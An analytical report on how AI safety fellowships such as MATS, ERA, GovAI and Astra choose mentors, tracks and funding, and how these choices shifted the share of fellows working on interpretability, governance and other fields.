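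According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff ask new fellows about their goals and first ideas, and a research manager works out what expertise each project needs. The manager then finds a suitable mentor. Fellows may suggest someone, but ERA does not promise anyone a particular mentor. Each fellow has one main mentor and a weekly hour-long call with them.

When people applied to MATS in 2023-24, they chose between named mentors. People applying to ERA can look up past mentors but don't know who will mentor their own cohort, so their applications should be a better guide to what they want to study than those MATS applications were. Still, ERA's applicants are not typical of everyone interested in AI safety, because someone set on working with a well-known interpretability researcher would probably apply to MATS.

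ERA largely lets fellows choose their own projects but divides them among three tracks: technical AI safety, AI governance and technical AI governance. ERA also calls these tracks streams, but each covers a broad field, unlike a stream at MATS. Technical AI governance deals with the tools that rules depend on, such as ways to track computing power, audit AI systems or check a company's claims about its models.

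For winter 2027, ERA plans to take 30–35 fellows, with 8–12 in a typical track. Two of the three tracks concern governance, so if the tracks were equal in size, two thirds of the fellows would work on governance. ERA says the numbers may vary with the quality of applicants.

ERA's 2024 call for applications was less specific. It gave no shares and offered four kinds of risk as inspiration for projects: malicious use, an AI race, failures within organisations, and rogue AI systems. The list of people ERA accepted is therefore the best check on Akash's figure.

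### ERA's mix since 2024

The table counts the fellows in each track on four of ERA's web pages. The 2024 figures come from *Our Fellows*, and the summer 2025 figures come from a later page with the same title. Neither page gives a year, but details about the fellows make the dates fairly clear. The 2026 figures come from *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*.

| Cohort | Technical safety | Technical governance | Governance | Both governance tracks |
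|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 20 of 28 (71%) |
| Summer 2025 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Winter 2026 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 17 of 26 (65%) |
| Summer 2026 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 17 of 24 (71%) |

Akash's estimate was right, if anything slightly low. The share has stayed between 65% and 71% for four cohorts, as we would expect from a programme that plans the sizes of its tracks.

However, some of the technical governance projects could easily count as technical safety. In 2024, one fellow in that track asked whether different ways of attacking language models exploit similar mechanisms, and another tried to make models' answers more faithful by having them run code. In summer 2026, a fellow tested how well models keep secrets, as a way to study hidden goals. MATS would probably have put that project under evaluations.

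Judging by their titles, about four of the 11 technical governance projects in 2024 and four of the eight in summer 2026 were of this kind. Counting them all as technical safety would lower the governance share to 57% in 2024 and 54% in summer 2026. A few projects would move from technical safety to governance, such as a technical safety fellow's 2025 project on safety frameworks for AI companies. On either count, more than half of ERA's fellows worked on governance in 2024, a few months after MATS ran a cohort with no governance mentors.

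### Where ERA found its governance mentors

ERA had governance mentors before it narrowed its programme to AI. ERA's *2024 Mentors* also lists 12 mentors from 2023, about eight of whom worked on policy, law or strategy. Three came from the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and one came from RAND. That same summer, MATS's search for governance mentors largely failed.

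Seven of ERA's 16 listed mentors for 2024 worked mainly on governance. Two were law professors, and one was a retired vice admiral who had commanded the US Navy's 7th Fleet. The others were an economics doctoral student, the head of a think tank, and researchers from GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Only two of the 16, Jesse Hoogland and Stephen Casper, had mentored for MATS the previous winter. Both count as interpretability mentors under the broad definition, so ERA and MATS had no governance mentors in common.

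ERA did not need a governance specialist for each of its 20 governance fellows, because 11 of them were in technical governance, where a technical researcher could often help. For example, Lorenzo Pacchiardi studied AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge and had earlier worked on standards for the European Union's AI Act. Josh Clymer of METR had published work on safety cases, which are arguments that an AI system is safe. ERA does not say who supervised whom, but if the seven governance specialists had supervised only the nine fellows in the governance track, they would have averaged fewer than two each. The whole programme had 1.75 fellows for every listed mentor, or fewer if the list is incomplete.

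ERA also asks relatively little of its mentors. On its current terms, a law professor in Denver could supervise a fellow in Cambridge on a familiar subject through one call a week. The professor would not have to propose a research agenda or read many applications. ERA doesn't explain why its mentors agree to take part, but these terms would suit someone who is willing to help one person and doesn't want to run a group.

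Research managers make this possible by handling regular project management and commenting on the research where they know the subject. ERA lists seven for its AI fellowship, or one for every three or four fellows in a cohort the size of summer 2026's. Two work on technical safety, two on technical governance and three on governance. Three of the seven are former ERA fellows, all from the governance tracks. ERA's lists of mentors also include at least four earlier research managers. A programme that plans for governance fellows can therefore produce some of the supervisors that later governance fellows will need.

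ERA can add a field in much the same way. It now has six research managers for a separate programme on AI security and hardware, and three for work on AI and biology. But its staff still need outside experts. In its call for the 2027 cohort, ERA said there were "only a handful of mentors and organisations" working to prevent catastrophic risks from AI.

Mentor supply also influenced ERA's choice of themes. In 2024, a reader asked why ERA had dropped every subject except AI. Someone replying on ERA's behalf cited the AI researchers in Cambridge, where ERA was working with three university centres, and called the city an ideal place to find mentors and research managers with AI expertise. The respondent gave even more weight to the success of former fellows in AI.

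Two former research managers were unconvinced. One pointed out that most of the Cambridge centres had been there for years, and that the AI fellows had outnumbered the others and been more senior, so their better careers proved little. The other, who had managed climate projects, said that ERA had had only seven climate fellows, most of them from the previous summer. Whoever was right, ERA considered both which risks mattered most and where it could find good supervision when it chose its theme.

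### Who chooses at GovAI, Astra and Anthropic

GovAI lets many of its fellows choose their own topic within AI governance. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes independent research on a subject of the fellow's choice. GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor from its staff or network. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a proposal with their supervisor's advice.

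In GovAI's other track, GovAI and its partner organisations, rather than the fellows, pitch the projects, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. Most of the projects are not traditional research. A fellow might manage a project or organise a series of events. In summer 2026, the partners included the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. This arrangement lets organisations get the work they need done without waiting for a fellow to think of it.

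Constellation's Astra Fellowship is closer to MATS because it is built around named mentors, but Constellation also sets the fields. The cohort that began in September 2026 had two tracks, one for experimental research and one for strategy and governance. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* gives AI alignment, control, model evaluations and scalable oversight as examples of the experimental work. The list doesn't include interpretability, but it isn't meant to be complete.

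Constellation opened the strategy and governance track because it wanted more people who understood AI safety well enough to start new projects and work out which threats other researchers should take seriously. In its announcement, it promised more than 25 mentors for the track, from organisations including the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It suggested that people who already had a strong pitch could apply to two of its other programmes, so Astra fellows probably don't need to arrive with a finished idea.

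If those 25 mentors are added to the 11 that Constellation listed for experimental research in mid-2026, strategy and governance would make up about 70% of the total. At least 38% of the mentors for the cohort that began in January 2026 came from governance organisations. The figures are not strictly comparable, because "strategy" covers more than governance and some of the earlier mentors may have worked on strategy too. They still suggest that a programme built around mentors can change its mix quickly by opening a track and recruiting for it. The share of fellows in strategy and governance could be quite different if the experimental mentors take larger groups.

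Anthropic gives its fellows close mentorship from its own researchers and about $15,000 a month for computing, and it also publishes lists of research it would like to see. A company's researchers mostly work on what the company considers important, so it would be difficult to tell whether a fellow's topic came from Anthropic's priorities or from the mentors available.

One project at Anthropic also shows why the mix of topics is hard to compare across programmes. Fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, as long as both models had started from the same base model. Harmful tendencies can spread in the same way. This research doesn't necessarily involve looking inside a model, and it does more than test what a model can do, so one programme might class it as evaluations and another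 as alignment.

| Programme | Who sets the fields | Who proposes the project | How fellows get a mentor | Agenda mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023-24 | Nobody directly; they follow from the mentors chosen | Usually mentor and fellow together | The mentor selects them | 44% interpretability |
| ERA, summer 2026 | Organisers, through three tracks | The fellow, with help from staff | Staff find one after admission | 71% governance and technical governance |
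| GovAI, winter 2027 | Organisers; governance only | The fellow, or an organisation on the applied track | On the research track, GovAI pairs them | Governance by design |
| Astra, autumn 2026 | Organisers, through two tracks | Fellows develop projects alongside their mentors | Constellation pairs them | About 70% of mentors in strategy and governance |

### Did themes or mentors make the difference?

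ERA's mix of topics differs from the one MATS had, but so do its mentors and applicants, who were not assigned to the two programmes at random. Someone who hoped to write about liability law had little reason to apply to MATS in 2023, and a programme in Cambridge can more easily recruit from the university's research centres. ERA's planned tracks may have produced its mix, or ERA may have planned tracks that suited the people it already knew.

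Three of the nine fellows in ERA's 2024 governance track wrote about how courts should make AI developers pay for harm. Two studied strict liability, which would make a developer pay even if it had not been careless. The third asked how large punitive damages should be when insurance is compulsory. Gabriel Weil, a mentor that year, is a law professor who studies how liability law could reduce the risks of AI.

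It is unlikely that a third of the track chose such a narrow subject without Weil's influence. Perhaps one or two fellows proposed it, ERA brought him in, and others became interested. His published work may also have influenced their ideas before they applied. Either way, a mentor's interests can shape a programme's research even when the programme chooses its fellows before their mentors.

The summer 2025 governance track had a different cluster, with four of its ten projects on China. One covered China's efforts to build its own chipmaking machines, and another covered how experts could help negotiate agreements between China and the United States. Three of the four fellows on these projects had already studied China or taken a degree there, so the topics probably came from the fellows. ERA could support them because it was free to look for mentors afterwards.

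The technical safety track is the best place to compare ERA with MATS, because ERA set no share for interpretability within it. Judging by titles, four of the eight technical projects in 2024 involved the internals of models. Two were about steering models through their internal activity, one was about how models make ethical decisions, and one used the mathematical theory that Hoogland works on to analyse small networks. That is half of the track, compared with 44% of the whole MATS cohort the previous winter. With only eight people, a single project changes the share by more than 12 points, so the gap between the programmes could easily have been larger. Still, it looks as though ERA's mix was much the same as MATS's here and very different in the fields ERA had planned.

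Some of the fellows who brought their own subject to ERA had discovered interpretability in earlier programmes. Itamar Pres, who worked on steering, had done Neel Nanda's training for MATS in summer 2023. Rocket and colleagues quote him as saying that he came out of it eager to do more and kept following the field. Einar Urdshals, who analysed small networks, traced his interest to AI Safety Camp, another research programme.

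This overlap also makes it misleading to treat the programmes as separate experiments. One of ERA's summer 2026 fellows had already completed two technical fellowships, including MATS, and one of ERA's current research managers has been a fellow at both. A fellow who studies interpretability at one programme and governance at another can count towards the mix of topics at each.

Interpretability has since become less common in ERA's technical track. One or two of the eight technical projects in summer 2025 involved model internals, and only one of the seven in summer 2026 clearly did. With so few projects, the decline could be chance. If it is real, fellows or mentors may have moved on to other problems, since ERA continued to list interpretability among the subjects it supports. A fall in interpretability's share at MATS over the same years could have a similar cause, even though MATS was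 trying to reduce that share.

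## What did MATS do to correct the imbalance?

MATS decided soon after the winter of 2023-24 that its fellows had done too much mechanistic interpretability. Rocket and colleagues reported in their retrospective that 37% of the closing talks had featured it. They said MATS would reduce interpretability's share of the next cohort through its choice of mentors and the number of places it gave each one, and would support more work on evaluations, oversight and control instead.

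MATS also promised two changes to how it found mentors. A board of senior people in AI safety would advise on the selection, so that the MATS executive no longer decided alone and outsiders had someone to hold to account. MATS would also add governance mentors, starting with technical governance, which it thought suited it best. This was partly a trial, and the results from summer 2024 would influence whether MATS continued with governance mentors.

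### The target for summer 2024

The retrospective did not include the size of the planned reduction. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave figures only after a reader noticed how many interpretability mentors were on the summer 2024 list and asked whether the change had been put off until winter.

| Field | Winter 2023-24 | Intended for summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 17% |
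| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% |

Oversight and control would gain ten points, about as much as interpretability would lose, but interpretability would still be the largest field. Evaluations would shrink slightly, although more were promised in the retrospective. In the discussion under the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, Kidd called control "a vital and growing component" of his own strategy.

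It is unclear whether MATS met the target, because it does not seem to have published which fields that summer's fellows worked in. MATS's *Can Rager*, a profile of a former fellow, reports about 90 fellows and 40 mentors and describes the mentors as the broadest selection in the programme's history.

One mentor counted 11 mechanistic interpretability mentors on the list of 39, excluding three others whom MATS had listed under interpretability. MATS therefore listed about 14 of the 39, or 36%, under interpretability. As a rough estimate, interpretability would have ended up very close to the target if those 14 had groups of average size.

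Neel Nanda, whose groups were usually much larger than average, warned in the same exchange that the number of fellows matters more than the number of mentors. If he took eight fellows that summer and the other 38 mentors shared the remaining 82 equally, interpretability would have had about 36 of the 90 fellows, or 40%. MATS decided how many fellows each mentor got, so it could have reached 35%, but only by giving the other interpretability mentors fewer than two each. The share probably fell that summer, but perhaps by only half as much as MATS intended.

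### Choosing mentors for winter 2024-25

MATS published much more about its next cohort. In *MATS mentor selection*, Filan and Kidd report that 87 people applied to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows. MATS expected to have about 80 places, only 36% of the number requested. It therefore had far more freedom to choose among mentors than in summer 2023, when it turned down only about two.

The promised board became a panel of 12 advisers. MATS listed about 100 candidates, invited about 30, and took the 12 who were available. They came from safety non-profits, safety teams at AI companies, policy think tanks and organisations that fund safety research.

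The advisers concentrated on applicants whose subjects they knew. They scored each one out of ten and could also give the minimum and ideal number of fellows for that person and say how confident they were. The median applicant received four scores, and everyone received at least three except one late applicant, who received one.

MATS staff then based their decisions on the average scores, taking account of the advisers' confidence and any conflicts of interest. They normally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more. They also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because they suspected the panel was still biased. In neglected fields, they paid special attention to specialists' scores.

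Under the rule, MATS could consider research priorities mainly when choosing among researchers who scored between 5 and 7. A governance researcher with a 5.5 could get in ahead of an interpretability researcher with a 6.5 if MATS thought the cohort needed governance more. An interpretability researcher with a 7.5 would normally get in however many others worked on interpretability. Staff had also set the cut-offs partly to end up with 80 fellows.

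MATS next decided how many fellows each mentor should have, based on the advisers' scores and recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings from research managers and former fellows. It also made some exceptions, including one for a very prominent researcher who came forward after the list was supposed to be final. It ended up with 77 fellows, slightly fewer than planned.

The table shows the result for each field. The applicants add up to 86, one fewer than the total that Filan and Kidd give.

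| Field | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| All fields | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. Applicants in oversight and control were about twice as likely to get in. As a result, interpretability accounted for 28% of applicants but only 18% of the mentors MATS accepted.

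Interpretability's share of the fellows was higher than its share of the mentors, at 23%, because its mentors had the largest groups. If they had taken the average of two fellows each, the field would have had 14 fellows instead of 18. So MATS reduced interpretability by accepting fewer mentors, but partly reversed the reduction by giving those mentors more places than average.

Governance went from no mentors the previous winter to six, but those six had only eight fellows between them. Applicants in governance and agency were also accepted at lower rates than those in evaluations or in oversight and control. So although MATS wanted variety, it did not generally favor the smallest fields. The two fields with the highest acceptance rates were the ones MATS had promised to expand in its retrospective.

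### How much of the fall was deliberate?

Interpretability's share of fellows fell from 44% to 23% in a year. The cohort's growth from 63 fellows to 77 explains only part of this. If the number of interpretability fellows had stayed at 28, their share would still have been 36%, but the number fell by about ten.

Interpretability's share might also have shrunk without any effort by MATS, if more researchers in other fields had applied to mentor. One way to estimate this is to assume that MATS accepted the same 44% of mentor applicants in every field and that each field's average group size stayed the same. Interpretability would then have had between 10 and 11 mentors and about 27 of about 78 fellows, or about 35% (34% if all the other fields are treated as one).

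On this estimate, interpretability's low acceptance rate reduced its share by about 12 percentage points. The other nine points of the fall came from changes in who applied to mentor and how many fellows mentors took.

The estimate assumes that additional interpretability mentors would have had as many fellows each, on average, as the seven MATS accepted. They would probably have had fewer, because one or two big groups can raise the average a lot. If eight of the 18 interpretability fellows were Nanda's, the other six mentors averaged only 1.7 each. If the additional mentors had also averaged 1.7, interpretability's share would have been about 32%, and the low acceptance rate would explain about nine points of the fall instead of 12.

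A low acceptance rate may not have been deliberate either. The advisers may have given interpretability applicants lower scores because their proposals were weaker, or because the advisers thought the field already had enough people, which would be a judgement about priorities made before MATS staff saw any results. Or the scores may have been similar across fields, and staff may have passed over interpretability applicants who scored between 5 and 7. Filan and Kidd do not give average scores by field, so these explanations are hard to separate. But MATS had announced the change in advance and the result matched, so at least some of it was probably intended.

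Some of the fall may also come from a change in labels. MATS's agency track that winter included shard theory, Alex Turner's idea that a trained model has many separate influences on its behaviour, each active in certain situations, instead of one overall goal. The previous winter, Turner had counted as an interpretability mentor under a broad definition. If MATS moved a five-fellow group like his from interpretability to agency, interpretability's share would fall by about six points even if nobody's work changed. It is unclear whether this happened, but Turner's team is hard to classify, and an analysis of the summer 2026 applications put it under both interpretability and control.

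MATS had some control over changes in who applied to mentor. Its search for governance mentors had produced seven expressions of interest by early 2024. If all seven people applied for that winter, they made up almost half of the governance applicants. Such recruitment lowers interpretability's share of the applicants before any adviser has scored them, so the estimate above counts it as a change in supply, even though MATS caused it deliberately.

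### A panel of interested experts

Six of the 12 advisers worked on interpretability and six on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Five worked on testing whether models are aligned, five on governance or security, and three on overseeing AI systems. Only three worked on cooperation between AI systems, the theory of agents or value alignment, which roughly correspond to MATS's agency track. These numbers add up to 28 because most advisers worked in several fields.

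Interpretability applicants had the lowest acceptance rate, even though half the panel worked on interpretability, which could have given the field an even larger share of MATS. Specialists may have been quicker to notice weak or repetitive proposals in their own field, or MATS staff may have corrected for a tendency to favour it.

The smaller fields had a different problem, a shortage of specialists to score applicants. Only three advisers specialized in agency, and 15 people applied to mentor in it. Almost every applicant received at least three scores, so unless all three specialists scored all 15 people, some of the scores must have come from advisers who mainly worked on something else. MATS's extra attention to specialists' scores would have helped, but it also meant one or two people could have a lot of influence over a small field.

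MATS at first kept the advisers' names secret and published only totals by field and employer. A reader objected that these totals gave outsiders almost no way to judge the panel, and wanted MATS to publish the names so that particular people would be accountable for the advice.

MATS replied that it had promised not to identify the advisers without their consent. It compared the process to anonymous journal peer review, where reviewers can be honest without fearing reprisals and the editors are responsible for the integrity of the result. The reader suggested letting advisers choose whether to be named, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds AI safety, had done with the people who recommended its grants. The reader also pointed out that anonymous review is fairly recent in the history of science and doubted that it had worked well.

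MATS later did roughly what the reader had suggested and named ten of the 12 in a comment on *MATS mentor selection*. The other two asked to stay anonymous. The ten included Nanda and Lee Sharkey, two of the best-known interpretability mentors at MATS, as well as Buck Shlegeris, who works on control, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic.

Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any score they gave themselves. But Nanda or Sharkey could still score other interpretability researchers who were competing with them for fellows. They could give a low score to leave more places for their own group, or a high one to help their field grow. There is no sign that either of them did this, and averaging limited any one adviser's influence. With four advisers scoring an applicant, one of them would have to change a score by two points to move the average by half a point, which would matter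 only if the applicant was already close to a cut-off.

For summer 2025, MATS kept the ten named advisers and added five more. The new advisers included Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, and Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who study how AI systems might cooperate. Readers could tell from the names that the panel had become stronger in two areas where MATS had few mentors, but not whether interpretability applicants had scored lower than others. MATS could show this by publishing the average score in each field, without revealing what any adviser had said about anyone.

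### More mentors and smaller groups

The number of people applying to mentor continued to rise. MATS received 115 mentor applications for summer 2025 and accepted about half, a slightly higher proportion than the previous winter. The programme ran with 57 mentors and 98 fellows. For winter 2026, the mentor acceptance rate fell to 27%.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
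| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | about 40 | 2.3 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

(MATS has not always counted mentors who share fellows in the same way, so small differences between cohorts mean little.)

As cohorts have grown, any one large group has become less important. Nanda's ten fellows were 16% of the cohort in winter 2023-24, but a group of eight is only 7% of a cohort of 120. MATS did not need to limit his group for this to happen. Giving Nanda fewer places was the simplest way to reduce interpretability's share in 2023, but it would now have less than half the effect.

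The correction does not seem to have caused an obvious drop in the quality of MATS's fellows. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares mentors' ratings of their fellows from summer 2024 to winter 2026, and the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten. But mentors judge fellows against their own expectations, and the comparison does not go back to the cohort with 44% in interpretability. The ratings are enough to rule out a collapse in quality, but they can't show whether the average fellow would have done better work in another field.

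### Shared streams and central review

Two changes in 2026 altered who makes some of the decisions about fellows, and neither was mainly about interpretability.

One measure was the megastream, a large joint stream in which a single application went to all the mentors. For autumn 2026, MATS calls it the "Anthropic Stream", and Anthropic runs the session at which researchers pitch their projects. The subjects still range from control and oversight to model internals and AI welfare.

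In an ordinary stream, MATS largely determines a fellow's field when it gives the mentor a place. In the shared stream, it sets only the total number of fellows. How many of them work on model internals depends on which projects the researchers propose and which ones the fellows prefer. A large shared stream would make it harder for MATS to have exactly 20% of a cohort work on interpretability. But because mentors in such a stream can supervise a project together, the mix depends less on how many fellows any one mentor is willing to take.

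The other change was to centralize the review of fellowship applicants. Each stream reviewed its own applicants until summer 2025. MATS added some central review for winter 2026 and made it fully central for summer 2026. According to an overview by MATS, an AI model screened about 2,200 applications and graded those that passed. In the empirical track, which covers research based on experiments with AI models, the applicants with the highest scores, about 600 people, could then apply to streams. Mentors still ranked the applicants they wanted.

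Central review mostly affects who gets a place, because each place already belongs to a stream. But it could make some fields harder to staff well. Mathematics counted for only 7% of the central score and engineering skills for 28%, although MATS found in its analysis that mathematical ability mattered most to the interpretability streams. A gifted mathematician with modest programming experience might therefore never reach the interpretability mentors who would want them. MATS suggested having reviewers give applicants an extra score for each group of fields.

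For the cohort that starts in January 2027, applicants to the empirical track also have to take standard tests of research judgement and programming before they can choose streams. MATS will then match applicants with mentors using both sides' preferences. This gives applicants some say over which of their possible mentors they join, but it still does not change how many places each field has.

### New tracks

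MATS no longer has a track for interpretability, which now falls under the broad empirical track. MATS says the subjects in that track share a method rather than a research agenda. This grouping makes sense for applicants, whose skills are often useful in several of these subjects. But the tracks no longer show how much interpretability research MATS supports, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is still keeping its 2024 promise.

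The empirical track remains by far the largest. According to MATS, 107 of the 126 people who received offers for summer 2026 had chosen it, sometimes along with other tracks, while 20 had chosen technical governance and 17 had chosen policy and strategy.

In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for biosecurity and another for people who want to start or run AI safety organisations. It announced them along with a move from two cohorts a year to three. The biosecurity projects include physical protection against engineered pathogens and mathematical models of which defences would save the most lives for their cost. Some of these projects would have been hard to fit into any of the five tracks MATS had two years earlier.

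Opening a track is closer to priority-driven allocation than anything MATS did in 2023. For its new founders' track, MATS argues that AI safety needs to grow quickly and is increasingly short of organisations, then looks for people who can help build them. It starts from a judgement about what the field needs, although mentors still have to agree to take part.

Kidd nevertheless compared MATS to an index fund when he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution in early 2026, because it supports many different theories about how to make AI safe. The comparison is only partly right. An index fund usually buys shares in proportion to each company's size, whether or not they are good value. A fellowship that worked this way would give most of its places to the fields with the most researchers. But in winter 2024-25 MATS accepted oversight and control mentors at twice the rate of interpretability mentors,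 which an index fund would not do.

### What the mentors will work on in winter 2027

MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists the winter 2027 streams by track, which gives the best available picture of the current mix. It lists 62 different streams, some of which appear in more than one track.

| Track | Streams | Share of the 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 37 | 60% |
| Policy and governance | 12 | 19% |
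| Biosecurity | 9 | 15% |
| Founding and field-building | 7 | 11% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 7 | 11% |
| Theory | 6 | 10% |
| Systems security | 4 | 6% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because of the overlaps. For example, seven of the nine biosecurity streams are also in the empirical track.)

About five of the 62 streams are mainly about interpretability. Nanda and Joshua Engels have one each, and a third belongs to Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI models. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai study how networks represent the world internally, and the Alignment Research Center tries to explain their behaviour mathematically.

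A broader count adds three more: Turner's team, the Anthropic stream, and a stream in which Andrew Saxe and Nischal Mainali develop theories of how networks learn. Depending on the definition, interpretability has between 8% and 13% of the streams, compared with between 26% and 43% of the mentors in winter 2023-24.

Its share of fellows will probably be higher than its share of streams, mainly because of Nanda's group. The Anthropic stream is large and only some of its fellows will study model internals, so it could raise or lower that share. The list could also change before January, as it did in 2023, when three well-known mentors dropped out.

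Interpretability's share of experimental research does not seem to have fallen much during 2026. In summer 2026, nine of the 35 streams in the empirical track (26%) were on interpretability, including Nanda's. For winter 2027, the broad count gives seven of the 30 empirical streams that are not also about biosecurity (23%). The difference is too small to mean anything, because reclassifying one stream would change the share by about three points. Interpretability's lower share of the whole programme in 2027 is therefore due more to the new tracks than to a further cut in interpretability.

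Some of the change also comes from the mentors. Sharkey is not on the winter 2027 list, and neither is Arthur Conmy, who had a stream in summer 2026. MATS may have turned them down, or they may not have offered to mentor. Those who remain may also do less of the research covered by the 2024 promise. Nanda has moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks towards practical safety problems. Conmy's summer stream was also practical, and tested whether interpretability techniques solved safety problems better than simpler methods. A fellow in either stream would still be counted under interpretability, but might have spent very little time on mechanistic interpretability as MATS understood it in 2024.

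Kidd does not seem to want to drop the more ambitious kind of interpretability. The Cognitive Revolution's interviewer asked whether there was still room for people who want to understand everything inside a model, now that many researchers think this will take too long. Kidd thought there was plenty. He reasoned that AI systems might soon be able to do decades of such research in a short time, so it would help if people had already started.

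Sixteen of the 62 streams are in policy and governance or in strategy and forecasting, up from none in winter 2023-24. The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, runs one of them. Richard Ngo also has a stream, which MATS lists under theory. In 2022-23, both men had declined to take MATS fellows beyond the initial training.

Other new mentors came from inside the programme. McKenna Fitzgerald, who co-wrote the retrospective on winter 2023-24, now has a stream in policy and governance. Lisa Thiergart, a former fellow who went on to work in technical governance, is one of three mentors in a stream on systems security. MATS could not find enough mentors outside technical research at first, but it has since helped to train a few.

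## Did funders try to change the mix?

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for much of MATS since its earliest cohorts. A funder that large could change what fellows study without choosing mentors itself, by paying for more places, showing more enthusiasm for some mentors than for others, or attaching conditions to its grants. It could also choose which fellows to fund to continue their projects, or pay another programme to cover a field that MATS neglects. Much of the evidence comes from Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and needs the goodwill of the funders he describes.

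### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy gave $1,008,127 for the second cohort, in 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)*, a copy of the grant record. It gave more than three times as much for the third cohort, with $2,047,268 going to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that worked with MATS, and $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support, a charity that later paid the fellows' stipends. The AI Safety Support grant appears in *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* (2022) from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

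Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $1,240,840 for the fourth cohort, in summer 2023, and the Berkeley non-profit received a separate grant. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records that Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, also received $245,000 for working with MATS.

Two entries cover November 2023, shortly before the cohort in which 44% of the fellows worked on interpretability. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023) records $2,641,368 for the programme in general, and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)* (2023) records $732,631 for the winter cohort. The second sum would pay for 61 stipends of $12,000, and MATS took 63 fellows. Open Philanthropy may therefore have based that sum on the number of places, regardless of what the fellows worked on.

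The next two cohorts (summer 2024 and winter 2024-25) shared $2,381,609 from Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and $3,382,029 from Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). The table totals these grants and lists the fields Open Philanthropy named when describing the programme.

| Grants for | Total | Fields named in the description |
|---|---|---|
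| Second cohort (2022) | $1.0 million | AI alignment |
| Third cohort (winter 2022-23) | $3.6 million | AI alignment |
| Fourth cohort (summer 2023) | at least $1.2 million | AI alignment |
| The programme, including winter 2023-24 | $3.4 million | AI alignment, interpretability and governance |
| Summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 | $5.8 million | AI alignment, interpretability and governance |
| Extensions (October 2024 and March 2025) | $3.0 million | AI alignment, interpretability and governance |

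Including the Conjecture grant, the total is about $18.2 million. The true figure is higher, because this total leaves out Open Philanthropy's support for MATS in November 2021 and December 2024.

The wording that Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2023 seems to repeat MATS's description of itself rather than state the funder's own priorities. Kidd named the same three fields in his appeal for donations to the summer 2025 cohort. The wording can hardly have been a condition that MATS met, because MATS had no governance mentors that winter. It also stayed the same after MATS had promised to reduce interpretability.

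These descriptions include no request for MATS to take fewer interpretability fellows or more fellows in any other field. But each is only about a paragraph long, and a grantmaker could make such a request in a phone call or a private agreement.

Open Philanthropy made the two large grants of 2024 at about the time MATS announced that it would reduce interpretability's share. Open Philanthropy may have approved of the plan or cared mainly about the number of people trained. It filed both grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", its work on getting more people to address such risks, while it filed some of its other MATS grants under its work on AI.

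### What extra places could do

A donor can change a programme's mix by paying for more places in the fields that have too few. To bring interpretability's share down from 44% to 35% in winter 2023-24 without cutting anyone's place, a donor would have had to fund 17 extra places in other fields, raising the cohort from 63 fellows to 80. In its appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, MATS put the cost of an additional fellow that winter at $22,400. The 17 places would have cost about $380,000, roughly a ninth of what Open Philanthropy gave in November 2023. MATS could have reached nearly the same share at no extra cost by moving six existing places to other fields.

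Donors on Manifund paid for 8.5 extra fellowship places that winter. These donations were general support, so the MATS executive decided which mentors received the places. MATS has not said how it used them. The extra places lowered interpretability's share from about 51% to 44% if none went to interpretability, or raised it from about 36% to 44% if all of them did.

Kidd told the Manifund donors that money from diverse sources allowed "larger programs with further research diversity". More money helped MATS add mentors. In spring 2024, he published a list of mentors for the summer and hoped to announce more once he had confirmed further funding. A programme with money for only 20 mentors may have to leave out a promising theorist whom it could include with money for 40.

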